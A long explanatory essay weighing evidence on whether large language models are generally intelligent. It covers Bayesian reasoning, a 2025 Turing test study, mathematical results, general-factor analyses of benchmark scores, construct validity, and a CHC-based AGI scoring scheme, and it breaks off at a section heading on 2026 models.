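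A table with a reply for every possible conversation could never exist. If each word of a conversation had only ten sensible continuations, a 100-word conversation could go 10^100 ways, and the observable universe has roughly 10^80 atoms. A system that fits in a data center must therefore work out most of its replies. Maudlin calls the size of the table irrelevant and says language models prove that an unintelligent system can be much smaller than the table. But this assumes that the models are unintelligent, which the two sides dispute. The table does show that behavior can't guarantee intelligence, but Chen and colleagues never said it could. They said only that evidence accumulates and no single test is decisive.

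Maudlin's point about background knowledge survives, and it becomes clearer in the standard formula for updating on evidence:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(behavior | general intelligence) ÷ P(behavior | no general intelligence)

Here P(behavior | general intelligence) is the probability of seeing the behavior if the system has general intelligence. Suppose a generally intelligent candidate has a 90% chance of answering a hard question correctly. For a person without notes or a phone, the chance of a correct answer without general intelligence might be 1%, so the answer multiplies the odds by 90. A model may have seen something very like the question in training. If its chance without general intelligence is 45%, the same answer only doubles the odds. Starting from even odds, the probability rises to about 99% for the person and 67% for the model. (These numbers are invented,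 and real ones would be hard to estimate.)

The formula also limits how fast evidence can accumulate. Five independent results that each double the odds multiply them by 32. But if a single alternative explanation, such as the model having memorized similar material, accounts for all five, together they may raise the odds little more than one result would. A long list of passed exams is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and a result that memorization cannot explain counts for much more.

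Alfredo Vannacci of the University of Florence goes further than Maudlin. In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that comparing people with models is unfair in principle. The human mind is a natural phenomenon whose workings are not fully understood, and the concept of intelligence came from it. Engineers built language models, and their operating principle, statistical optimization of next-word prediction, is known. Vannacci holds that this principle is enough to explain what the models do, so there is no need to add intelligence to the explanation. To establish AGI, someone would have to find behavior that the known mechanism can't fully account for.

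No machine could pass this test, however capable, because everything a machine does has a mechanical explanation. People would fail it too if neuroscientists ever completed an account of the brain, yet they would presumably still be intelligent. Explanations at different levels can both be correct. For example, transistors switching on and off fully explain why a chess program moved its bishop, and it is also correct to say that the program moved it to protect its king.

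"Next-word prediction" also explains less than it seems to, because it describes what developers trained the network to do but not the procedures the network developed to do it. Leon Bergen says in Johnson's article that "we do not understand why we were successful". Researchers have found a few of these procedures. One commenter on Leiter Reports points to "induction heads", parts of a network that look for an earlier appearance of the current fragment and predict whatever followed it. If a passage contains the invented name "Blick Daxon" once, and then "Blick" again, an induction head makes "Daxon" a more likely prediction. The network cannot have memorized an invented name, so it must be applying a rule. The rule is very simple, though, and falls far short of general intelligence.

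Ali Hasan, also on Daily Nous, notes that the comment doesn't address John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese follows a rule book to produce perfect written answers in Chinese. Searle concludes that following rules is not understanding. The usual reply is that the person and the rule book together might understand Chinese even though the person alone does not, and the debate has continued since 1980. One could limit the objection by defining intelligence as the ability to solve problems, which the room plainly has, and treating understanding as something further. Critics who think intelligence includes understanding will not accept this.

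Eryk Salvaggio, a researcher at Cambridge, objects in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (2026) that the test is circular. Salvaggio says that engineers built language models to produce the outward signs of thought, so those signs can't show that thought is present. A model that passes the bar exam behaves *as if* it knows the law. The objection is strong for conversation, where developers reward replies that people like. It is weaker for tasks where looking right is not enough. Salvaggio partly accepts this about programming, since code either runs or it doesn't, and a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to tell from one that can. Proofs that a computer checks line by line are similar, because a proof that only sounds mathematical won't pass.

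Quattrociocchi and colleagues offer evidence that different processes can produce the same output. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, and could then do the same with photographs they had never seen, although few would say the pigeons reasoned abstractly about people. In a more recent experiment, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources, and their final classifications often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models tended to answer confidently anyway.

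This weakness bears directly on whether to trust a model's judgment. But the researchers found it by varying the evidence and comparing the answers, which is a test of behavior. The experiment therefore supports using more thorough behavioral tests, and only weakly supports the idea that behavior cannot reveal intelligence.

### The Turing test of 2025

In 1950 Turing proposed an imitation game in which a judge converses in writing with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the game with modern systems at Chen and colleagues' university. (This is Benjamin Bergen, not Leon Bergen.) The paper later appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* with an additional experiment.

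Jones and Bergen had each judge use a split screen to chat with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then say which was the person. They assigned the roles at random and registered their plan in advance. They recruited 126 undergraduates and, separately, 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In some rounds, they told the program only that it was in a Turing test. In others, they also gave it the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Dolan (2026) reports in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* that the additional experiment had 205 new participants and lasted 15 minutes per round.

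| System | Persona | Length of chat | Judged to be the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 5 minutes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 5 minutes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 5 minutes | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 5 minutes | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s | No | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 5 minutes | 21% |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 15 minutes | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 15 minutes | 56% |
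| ELIZA | No | 15 minutes | 17% |

Because the judge must choose which of the two is the person, a program that nobody could tell from a person would score about 50%. GPT-4.5 scored 73%, so judges picked the real person only 27% of the time. A score that far above 50% means the judges could tell the two apart to some extent but mistook the program for the person. They tended to take spelling mistakes and gaps in knowledge as signs of a person, so a program could score higher by hiding what it knew. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Benjamin Bergen concludes that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness" and that the winning traits were not the kind of problem solving Turing probably had in mind.

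Quattrociocchi and colleagues dismiss the Turing test as a measure of how gullible the judges are. They cite an earlier chatbot, Eugene Goostman, which reportedly passed by exploiting superficial cues. Jones and Bergen's comparison with ELIZA partly answers this objection. Judges chose ELIZA, a sixty-year-old program, over a real person in nearly a quarter of the rounds, which suggests that the task is hard to do in five minutes. But they rejected it far more often, so they weren't completely gullible.

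The result supports the limited claim that a language model, given a suitable persona, can pass for a person in a short written chat with someone who has no special training. The persona, which people wrote, mattered a great deal. Most judges made small talk, so the test did not cover many subjects or involve difficult work.

It also fits awkwardly with the second premise. Chen and colleagues say that general intelligence does not require human likeness, so they presumably would not count GPT-4.5's 36% without a persona against it. But by Bayes' rule, passing a test can raise the probability of a hypothesis only if failing would lower it. Seeming human therefore can't be evidence for general intelligence if failing to seem human is no evidence against it. They could say that the lowest tier requires adequate conversation, not impersonation. That is a reasonable standard, but ordinary use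 of chatbots is better evidence that models meet it than the 73% is.

### Expert performance and new mathematics

The argument therefore depends mostly on the expert tier. Quattrociocchi and colleagues object that a benchmark isolates a narrow skill, and that developers increasingly train models on benchmarks or very similar material. They cite a 2025 study of medical AI in which models kept answering correctly when key information was missing, yet became unstable after minor changes to the questions. If a model can still name the right diagnosis after someone removes the scan, its earlier correct answer was poor evidence that it could read scans.

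Their economic evidence is less convincing. They cite a forecast that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and a 2025 finding that only a minority of firms had seen meaningful returns. The productivity figure is a prediction rather than a measured result, and returns can be low because firms are slow to adopt a capable system. Chen and colleagues reply that profitability may result from general intelligence but does not define it. Both figures are more relevant to whether a model can replace a worker than to whether it is generally intelligent.

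Both sides also cited scores that were soon out of date. In the discussion at Leiter Reports, one reader cited accuracies of 2% to 14% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, as proof that models had ample room for improvement. Another pointed out that a new generation of models had appeared since those tests. Wu (吴, 2026) reports in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* that by September, Astra was scoring 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics. It scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which consists of complex professional tasks. The expert tier requires competent practical reasoning as well as solved problems, and the evidence for practical reasoning is weaker.

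The critics' factual claims have dated most in mathematics. Mathematics is a good place to look for novelty because a model can't have memorized a proof that nobody has written yet. At the beginning of 2026, the main examples were problems from the long list left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Quattrociocchi and colleagues, following the mathematician Terence Tao, said that AI had solved some of them by rapidly searching and recombining existing techniques, and that some Erdős problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than deep.

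That was a fair description at the time. A research paper presenting AI solutions to several Erdős problems, quoted at length on Leiter Reports, was just as cautious, calling its own classification of the results an upper bound on their novelty. Previously announced AI solutions to four other Erdős problems had turned out to repeat published work. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper answered one problem, apparently without that paper's authors noticing. The research paper concluded that the right expert could easily have solved any of the problems it answered.

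Neglect can't explain the Navier–Stokes result of September 2026, because mathematicians had known about the problem for generations and it carries a million-dollar prize. OpenAI's system proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, and a computer checked the proof. It is no longer tenable to claim, as one reader of Leiter Reports did in February, that there is no evidence that language models can produce original proofs and no reason to expect any.

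One reason not to read too much into the result is that the credit is in dispute. Live Science reported in September 2026 that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work he had done with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, AI deserves less credit for the central idea, though turning it into a complete proof would still be far beyond anything in the Erdős examples.

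The other reason concerns what counts as "the system". The proof came from OpenAI's internal model, not Astra, and about 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, Live Science reports. Chen and colleagues compare models with individual people, but 10,000 agents are more like a large research institute. One reader of Leiter Reports had already complained that the *Nature* comment never says what "an LLM" is, or whether two conversations with the same model involve one intelligence or two. The distinction matters when thousands of copies divide up the work, though it seems minor for a single chat.

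Some critics would say that even this proof only recombined known ideas. They often argue that language models can only interpolate (estimate between known examples), not extrapolate (go beyond them). One reader of Leiter Reports imagines a model writing a Beatles song in the style of the composer Anton Webern but never coming up with "Eleanor Rigby".

The distinction between interpolation and extrapolation is much less clear for language than on a simple graph. With 1,000 known examples and a single measurement, such as height, a new case will fall between the smallest and largest known values 99.8% of the time. With 1,000 independent measurements, it will fall within the known range on all of them only about 14% of the time. Language models work with thousands of numbers at once, so almost any new input is outside the known examples in some respect. Another reader makes this general point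 and doubts that the distinction is useful for judging language models. A third, who believes that models only interpolate, adds that most human work, including most science, is interpolation too, which would mean that ruling out recombination also rules out most scientists.

### Long tasks and independence

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also said that models lacked persistent goals, struggled with long reasoning and depended heavily on people to set up, evaluate and correct their work. Chen and colleagues conceded that models don't act unprompted, but compared a model to the Oracle of Delphi, which could be intelligent while only answering questions.

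By September both descriptions needed revising. The Chinese technology outlet Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) reports that Astra can work on its own for several days on tasks that span different kinds of job. That is hard to reconcile with a general inability to do long tasks, and it is much more than an oracle does. But Huxiu also reports that Astra's independent working time falls from 12 hours to 70 minutes when the required success rate rises from 50% to 80%. So the critics were wrong about length and partly right about reliability. Another model may already do better than 70 minutes, since METR's 80% figure for the Mythos preview was over three hours in May, though the two figures may not be comparable.

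The objection about unfamiliar situations has weakened in a similar way. The AGI Society reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on the benchmark of unfamiliar games. Huxiu says that Astra invented its own notation to keep track of these environments but discarded it after each one. A person who worked out a useful notation would normally keep it. According to Wu, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, called Astra's result an important advance in generality but said it was not claiming the model was AGI.

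These results came after the *Nature* comment, so they can't show that its conclusion was justified in February. But they make the fourth premise much stronger for the models of December 2026, especially in mathematics, where AI has begun to reach the superhuman tier that Chen and colleagues said nobody should require.

### The premise that carries the disagreement

Someone who rejects any inference from behavior to intelligence, as Maudlin comes close to doing, has no reason to care about Astra's scores. But few critics hold that position consistently. Quattrociocchi and colleagues spend much of their reply on behavioral failures, such as brittleness and misplaced confidence, and would presumably be more impressed if those failures went away. They disagree with Chen and colleagues mostly about the second premise, in particular the word "sufficient".

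Chen and colleagues admit that any exact threshold is arbitrary. They rely instead on clear cases: a person has general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't. This method works for things that closely resemble a clear case, such as a person with an average education or a better calculator, but current models resemble neither people nor calculators. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, Melanie Mitchell describes models that beat people at advanced mathematics and then fail at simple problems. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* rejects the idea that AI moves along a single line from narrow AI through the human level to superintelligence, and calls intelligence that doesn't follow the familiar human pattern "strange".

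Until recently, nobody had to decide which human abilities were essential to general intelligence, because they occurred together. Anyone who could prove a research-level theorem could also remember yesterday's work and learn a colleague's way of doing things. Language models have some of these abilities without the others. If sufficient breadth means competence across most subjects that people can discuss and work on in text, the best current models have it, and the conclusion of the *Nature* comment is probably right. If it also includes retaining what one has learned, or working reliably for days without supervision, then proving more theorems would not be enough, and the models don't yet have it.

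## What a test score implies about broader ability

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so a good mark in history helps to predict how quickly someone will learn an insurance firm's procedures, even though the exam doesn't resemble the job. If language models' scores on different tasks are related in the same way, a high exam score is evidence about how well a model would do many kinds of work that nobody has tested it on; otherwise, it is evidence of little beyond how well the model does on that exam.

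### Predicting one score from another

People's scores on different mental tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average, according to research summarized in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024). A correlation of 1 would mean that one score determines the other exactly, and a correlation of 0 would mean that knowing one score doesn't help in guessing the other.

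Suppose the correlation between two tests is 0.5 and an applicant scores two standard deviations above the average on the first, which is about the 98th percentile. (The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread, and about two-thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average.) The best guess for the applicant's second score is 0.5 × 2 = 1 standard deviation above the average, or the 84th percentile. That guess could be well off, but if scores follow a bell curve, the applicant has about an 88% chance of beating the median on the second test, compared with 50% if the first score were unknown.

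The employer also relies on many abilities that no exam tests. For example, almost everyone who can pass a law exam can remember what a manager said the day before, so nobody tests for it.

### How to extract the general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed a single underlying variable, g, to account for the positive correlations among mental tests. To extract such a factor, one starts from a table of correlations. These numbers are invented but typical of people:

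| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Arithmetic | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Puzzles | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 |

Assume that one factor accounts for all three correlations. Each test then has a loading, which is its correlation with the factor, and the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings. Call the loadings v, a and p:

v × a = 0.56, v × p = 0.48, a × p = 0.42

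Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives v² = 0.56 × 0.48 ÷ 0.42 = 0.64, so v is 0.8, a is 0.7 and p is 0.6. The square of a loading is the share of that test's variance (the differences among people's scores) that the factor accounts for. Here the shares are 64%, 49% and 36%, about 50% on average. The remaining variance comes from skill specific to each test and from luck.

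Three tests can't show whether a single factor explains their correlations, because three correlations and three unknown loadings give three equations in three unknowns, which usually have a solution. Four tests give six correlations but only four loadings, so a single factor can fail to fit.

Many studies of AI use a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most total variance. Its percentages are higher because it also captures some of the variance specific to each test. In the table above, the first component accounts for 66% of the variance, compared with 50% for the factor.

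Psychologists still disagree about what g is. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, separates the well-established statistical pattern, that scores on different tests correlate, from the theory that one mental capacity causes it. Tests could also correlate because each draws on an overlapping sample of many small abilities. Krakauer notes that g strongly predicts job performance. An employer can use that prediction without knowing which theory is right, as long as the applicant comes from the population in which psychologists found the pattern.

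### The general factor across models

Ilić and Gignac looked for the same pattern in language models, with each model taking the place of a person. In March 2024 they downloaded the scores of 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many were near-copies of one another, so they kept only 591 for their main analysis. The 12 tests covered knowledge, reading, mathematics and commonsense reasoning.

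Every correlation between the tests was positive, averaging 0.73. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in people. Three of the tests are enough to repeat the calculation above. School word problems correlated 0.80 with a broader mathematics test and 0.67 with US history, and mathematics correlated 0.78 with history. The resulting loadings are 0.83 for word problems, 0.97 for mathematics and 0.81 for history.

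The choice of tests probably makes the factor look stronger than it is. None of the 12 tests measured spatial ability, short-term memory or speed, and half had more than 500 questions, which reduces the role of luck. The average correlation among the six shortest tests was 0.63, still above the human figure. A single factor also fit the data poorly, so Ilić and Gignac added a second for knowledge and reading.

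Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result in *AI Cartography*, using more than 4,000 entries from a public leaderboard. A general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark predicted held-out answers better than a general factor alone. They warn that many entries are modified versions of a few base models, so 4,000 entries provide much less information than 4,000 human test-takers would. Other studies have found between one and three factors. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes this variation to changing sets of models and to benchmarks that cover too little.

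Progress over time can also produce a general factor. Among children aged 5 to 15, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both grow with age. Similarly, newer models tend to beat older ones at nearly everything. The research group Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. It warns that progress over time can produce such correlations.

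Krakauer tried to remove the effect of time. The data covered 14 benchmarks and 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, but most of the scores were missing. Only 19 models had scores on all five core tests, which covered general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science.

| Models | Number of models | Number of tests | Variance in the first component |
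|---|---|---|---|
| All with complete scores | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| The same, with the time trend removed | 19 | 5 | 77% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 7 | 5 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 5 | 77% |
| September 2024 onward | 4 | 4 | 64% |

These percentages are not comparable with the 66% above because they come from principal components and very few tests. For five human tests with a typical correlation of 0.47, the first component would explain about 58% of the variance. Even 77% is well above that, so progress over time explains only part of the pattern.

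The "fall" in Krakauer's title is less certain. Krakauer attributes it to specialization, as some developers built models that reason at length before answering and others concentrated on code. But each period includes only seven models. Their average score also rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, and correlations tend to shrink when scores bunch up near the top of a test. The 64% comes from four models, too few for the significance test Krakauer used elsewhere. Where the test was possible, a second factor was never significant.

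Krakauer also argues that models trade some abilities for others. The evidence is that most correlations between test scores turn negative once the general component is subtracted, and the average correlation is −0.24. This is weak evidence, because the subtraction alone would produce almost the same average. The five tests had nearly equal weights in the general component, so what remains of each model's five scores must add up to roughly zero, and five equally variable quantities that always add up to zero have an average correlation of −0.25.

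### Why a factor across models doesn't make any model general

A general factor describes how the members of a group differ from one another, not what any of them can do. If a hundred pocket calculators differed only in how many digits they could handle, their scores on addition, multiplication and square roots would correlate almost perfectly. This would produce a very strong general factor, even though none of the calculators would have general ability.

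Correlations also don't depend on the level of the scores. If every model did 30 points worse on a test, that test's correlations with the other tests would stay the same. If every model scored zero on a test of remembering last week's work, that test would have no variance and would drop out of the analysis. The analysis can therefore find a strong general factor even when every model in the sample has a gap that disqualifies it from a job.

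Ilić and Gignac discuss an earlier proposal, co-written by Gignac, to define "AGI" as the pattern of positive correlations, since people show this pattern at every level of ability. Under that definition, a group of very weak models could have AGI, which is not what Brockman or Huang meant. Ilić and Gignac chose the more cautious term "artificial general ability", partly because the models might be showing learned expertise more than intelligence.

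The comparison with human workers depends heavily on why models' scores correlate across benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers work on each one separately because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look about the same in both worlds, but only in the deep world would there be reason to expect a strong model to do well at a job that nobody prepared it for.

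The evidence so far is thin. In Epoch AI's data, the first component captured about half of the variance. A second component, only borderline significant, was associated with high scores on agent tasks and low scores on vision and advanced mathematics. The models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models had not become exceptional at mathematics as a result. Epoch AI counts this as slight evidence for the contingent world. Dhar and colleagues similarly show that the models with the best scores on abstract puzzles are not always the ones people prefer to use.

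Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) add in *Position* that the shared cause could be the amount of computing power used in training. If so, a new "intelligence" benchmark that agrees with the old ones might only be another measure of computing power. The agreement would be evidence that the new benchmark measures intelligence only if there were already good reason to think the old ones did.

A better check would test whether models with high general scores also do well on tasks developers had not prepared for. Epoch AI suggests this but points out that outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't be sure what is unfamiliar to a model.

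### Whether a test measures what its name suggests

Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. For example, a mathematics exam written in difficult English has low construct validity for a student who is still learning English, because it partly measures reading.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Most of the articles (78%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered any evidence of construct validity, 32% included a comparison with a human baseline, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The review stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so current practice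 may differ.

Many benchmarks take their questions from exams for people, which can make the scores misleading for language models. In a competition where calculators are banned, the organizers choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A student who wins can presumably also multiply larger numbers, given time. Bean and colleagues warn that we can't assume the same of language models, which have struggled with larger numbers, so a model's competition score would not predict how well it handles them.

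One way to check construct validity is to see whether tests of the same ability rank models more alike than tests of different abilities do. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applied this check to 53 models and 56 benchmarks. "Reasoning" and "knowledge" benchmarks failed it, because two benchmarks of the same kind agreed on rankings only about as closely as one of each kind did. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that a strong general factor could produce this result even if the tests were well designed. Still, a high score on a reasoning benchmark is poor evidence that a model is good at reasoning in particular.

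In a subset of the benchmarks, a shared format, such as multiple choice or written answers graded by another model, predicted similar model rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. One social bias benchmark ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks did than like other bias benchmarks did. A typical question on it says that John and Maria often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the question doesn't give enough information to tell, and a model could miss it through prejudice or careless reading.

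### Equal scores, unequal abilities

Even a test that works well for people can fail for models. Comparing the two requires measurement invariance, the condition that equal scores mean equal ability in both groups. Sühr and colleagues use the standard definition:

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

- X is the score on the test.
- ξ (xi) is the ability that the test is supposed to measure.
- g is the group, such as people or language models.
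- F is the probability distribution of scores.

In words, once you know someone's ability, knowing their group should not change the score you expect. Suppose a person's score is 20 + 10 × ability. Models have memorized some of the material, so their score is 50 + 10 × ability. A person and a model both score 70. The person's ability is 5 and the model's is 2, although nothing on the answer sheets would reveal the difference. (These numbers are also invented.)

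A model can get the same score as a typical person on a personality test for a different reason. These tests usually pair statements such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", and reverse the scoring of the second. On a scale from 1 to 5, a moderately talkative person might answer 3 to both and score 3. A model that tends to agree with everything might answer 4 to both. Reversing the second answer turns it into a 2, so the model also averages 3. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports agreement bias in models as large as 1.5 points on such a scale.

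Ability tests have a similar problem, because questions that are hard for people need not be hard for models:

- On China's college entrance exam, *GAOKAO-Eval* (2024) found that models' success depended only weakly on the difficulty of the question.
- None of 18 models answered school test questions enough like students to replace them in trials of new questions, as *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) reports.
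- Ten models found a Brazilian national exam of 1,031 questions systematically easier than students did, according to a result cited in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026).

Today's best models would probably get most school questions right, which would hide this mismatch without removing its cause.

Invariance can also fail among models when a test is given in another language. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found that, after allowing for overall differences, 48% of the questions on a school mathematics benchmark and 32% on a general knowledge benchmark were significantly easier or harder than in English. Across both benchmarks, the chance of a correct answer shifted by an average of about 22 percentage points.

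Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using human tests to evaluate AI and build tests specifically for it. That goes too far for some purposes. If a model correctly matches invoices to payments on a random sample of a firm's own invoices, the firm can use it for that task without a theory of the model's hidden abilities. The firm needs invariance only when it uses the result to predict how the model will do on untested work, such as the rest of a bookkeeper's job. People who claim that a model has human-level ability because it passed an exam are nearly always making that kind of prediction.

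Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks can rank models. They cite a 2019 study that rebuilt two well-known image tests with new pictures. The order of the models stayed nearly the same, but their accuracy changed considerably. If the same is true of language models, a benchmark could reliably show that one model is better than another and still be wrong about whether either beats the median human, because that comparison depends on how high the models score.

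### What makes scores too high or too low

Scores are too high if the training data included the test questions or close copies of them, a problem researchers call contamination. This can happen by accident because popular benchmarks are all over the web. Bean and colleagues cite evidence that models did significantly worse on new problems written to resemble those in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

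Developers can also train a model on tasks that resemble the test. The model then gains a real skill, but its score overstates how far that skill extends. One widely used knowledge benchmark has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so training a model to improve in law would raise its average score far more than training it to improve equally in chemistry, though neither would make it much more intelligent.

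A newer version of a test can show how much prior exposure matters. Epoch AI had models play Slay the Spire, a strategy card game that is nearly ten years old, and then its 2026 sequel, which models know less about. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its games at the original's hardest setting and 35% at the sequel's. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, and the best human players win an estimated 95% of games there, compared with 85% in the original. Switching to the sequel multiplied the human players' odds of winning by about 3.4 and Astra's by about 2.6. So prior knowledge may have helped Astra somewhat with the original, but it can't account for most of Astra's ability. The comparison is rough because the two games have much in common and the human figures are estimates.

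A test score can just as easily understate a model's ability. A scoring program that expects "B" may reject "The answer is B". Desai and colleagues encountered this problem when they compared their rankings with those from an earlier project that had first shown models some worked examples. The average correlation between the two sets of rankings was only 0.25 on four benchmarks with strict answer formats, compared with 0.74 on ten others. Only three models appeared in both projects, so these numbers are very imprecise, but the researchers dropped all four benchmarks. The harness can affect scores even more, as it did for Astra on the benchmark of unfamiliar games.

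The benchmark may also contain mistakes, such as an answer key that marks correct answers wrong. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks in October 2026, it rated one as verified and three as flawed, and could not find enough information to judge the other four.

Withholding tools may make a score too low, depending on what the test is meant to measure. Krakauer compares testing a model without its tools to measuring a literate person's intelligence while forbidding them to write. That objection is fair if the test is meant to show what the model can do at work, where the median bookkeeper has a spreadsheet. But if it is meant to show whether the model itself can do arithmetic, giving it a calculator would defeat the purpose.

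## Scoring models on the full range of human cognitive abilities

A high score on one benchmark is weak evidence about abilities the benchmark doesn't test. To address this, Hendrycks and colleagues designed a set of tests in October 2025 that covers nearly all the cognitive abilities psychologists measure in people. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%.

The list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after three psychologists. The theory groups together mental tests whose scores correlate especially closely. It has three levels: the general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities, such as keeping a beat, at the bottom. Almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give one-on-one now follow the theory to some degree.

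The theory describes people, however. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) points out that a CHC list can keep a set of tests varied without showing that the abilities of AI systems divide up in the same way. For example, on tests of working memory, the ability to hold and manipulate information for a short time, GPT-5 got full marks with text and none with sound, so a user can learn little about either from a single "working memory" score.

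### What counts as full marks

Each of the ten domains is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

| Domain | Sample task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explain the difference between nominal and real interest rates | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a document of several pages | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Find the critical points of a function of two variables | 4 | 10 |
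| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden sorting rule from feedback, and notice when it changes | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Answer questions about a film just after watching it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Explain the plot of a 3,000-word story two days after reading it | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible in a minute | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Decide which flat pattern cannot fold into a given cube | 0 | 4 |
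| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech over background noise | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Say as quickly as possible which of two numbers is larger | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each domain's points come from smaller tests, many of them pass or fail, and some of the pass marks use existing benchmarks. A model earns both arithmetic points if it scores above 95% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, with no sign that it memorized them. For both science points, it needs the top grade in two of three subjects on the Advanced Placement exams, which American high school students take for college credit.

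Other pass marks are human percentiles. For induction (finding the rule behind a pattern), the testers use two private sets of Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker picks the shape that completes a pattern. They give the model each puzzle once in words and once as a picture. In each format, a score below the human median gets 0 points, a score from the 50th to just under the 90th percentile gets 1, and a score at or above the 90th gets 2.

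The tests of long-term memory storage have a stricter setup. The tester shows the model something, such as a phone number, a limerick or a new cipher with a name. The tester then asks about it in a new session with external tools switched off, typically after what Hendrycks and colleagues call "48 hours' worth of experiences".

Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks instead of supplying a fixed set of questions, and anyone can grade a model by hand with the best tests available. This makes it harder for developers to train on the answers, but it also means two careful graders could give the same model different total scores.

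### Where GPT-5 gained and lost points

GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4. Twelve of those points came from images and sound, which the tested version of GPT-4 could not process. Most of the rest came from reasoning (7), mathematics (6), and reading and writing (4).

Vision was still GPT-5's most widespread weakness, and it probably accounts for about 11 of the 43 points the model missed: six in visual processing, three in working memory and two in reasoning. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) describes these gaps in detail. Adam Khoja also co-wrote the AGI definition. On part of a spatial reasoning test, GPT-5 scored 70.8% and people averaged 88.9%. The best models did only slightly better than chance at judging whether the events in a video were physically possible.

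The two points in reasoning are for solving Raven's matrices as pictures. Top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when given the same puzzles in words, which put them above most people. An engineer found that enlarging a similar puzzle, without changing its logic, made models much worse at it. Khoja and Hiscott conclude that the problem is probably perception rather than reasoning. If they are right, the ten domains are less separate than the table suggests, and better vision alone would raise several scores.

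GPT-5 lost four more points for hallucination, or stating falsehoods as fact. To pass, a model needs a hallucination rate below 5% on a test of obscure factual questions without web search. GPT-5's rate was over 30%. In the speed domain it passed only reading, writing and arithmetic. Time spent "thinking" counts against the model, and GPT-5 was slow with images and sound.

GPT-5 scored zero in only one whole domain, long-term memory storage. Developers stop changing a model's weights after training, so conversations don't change the model itself.

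### Models released in 2026

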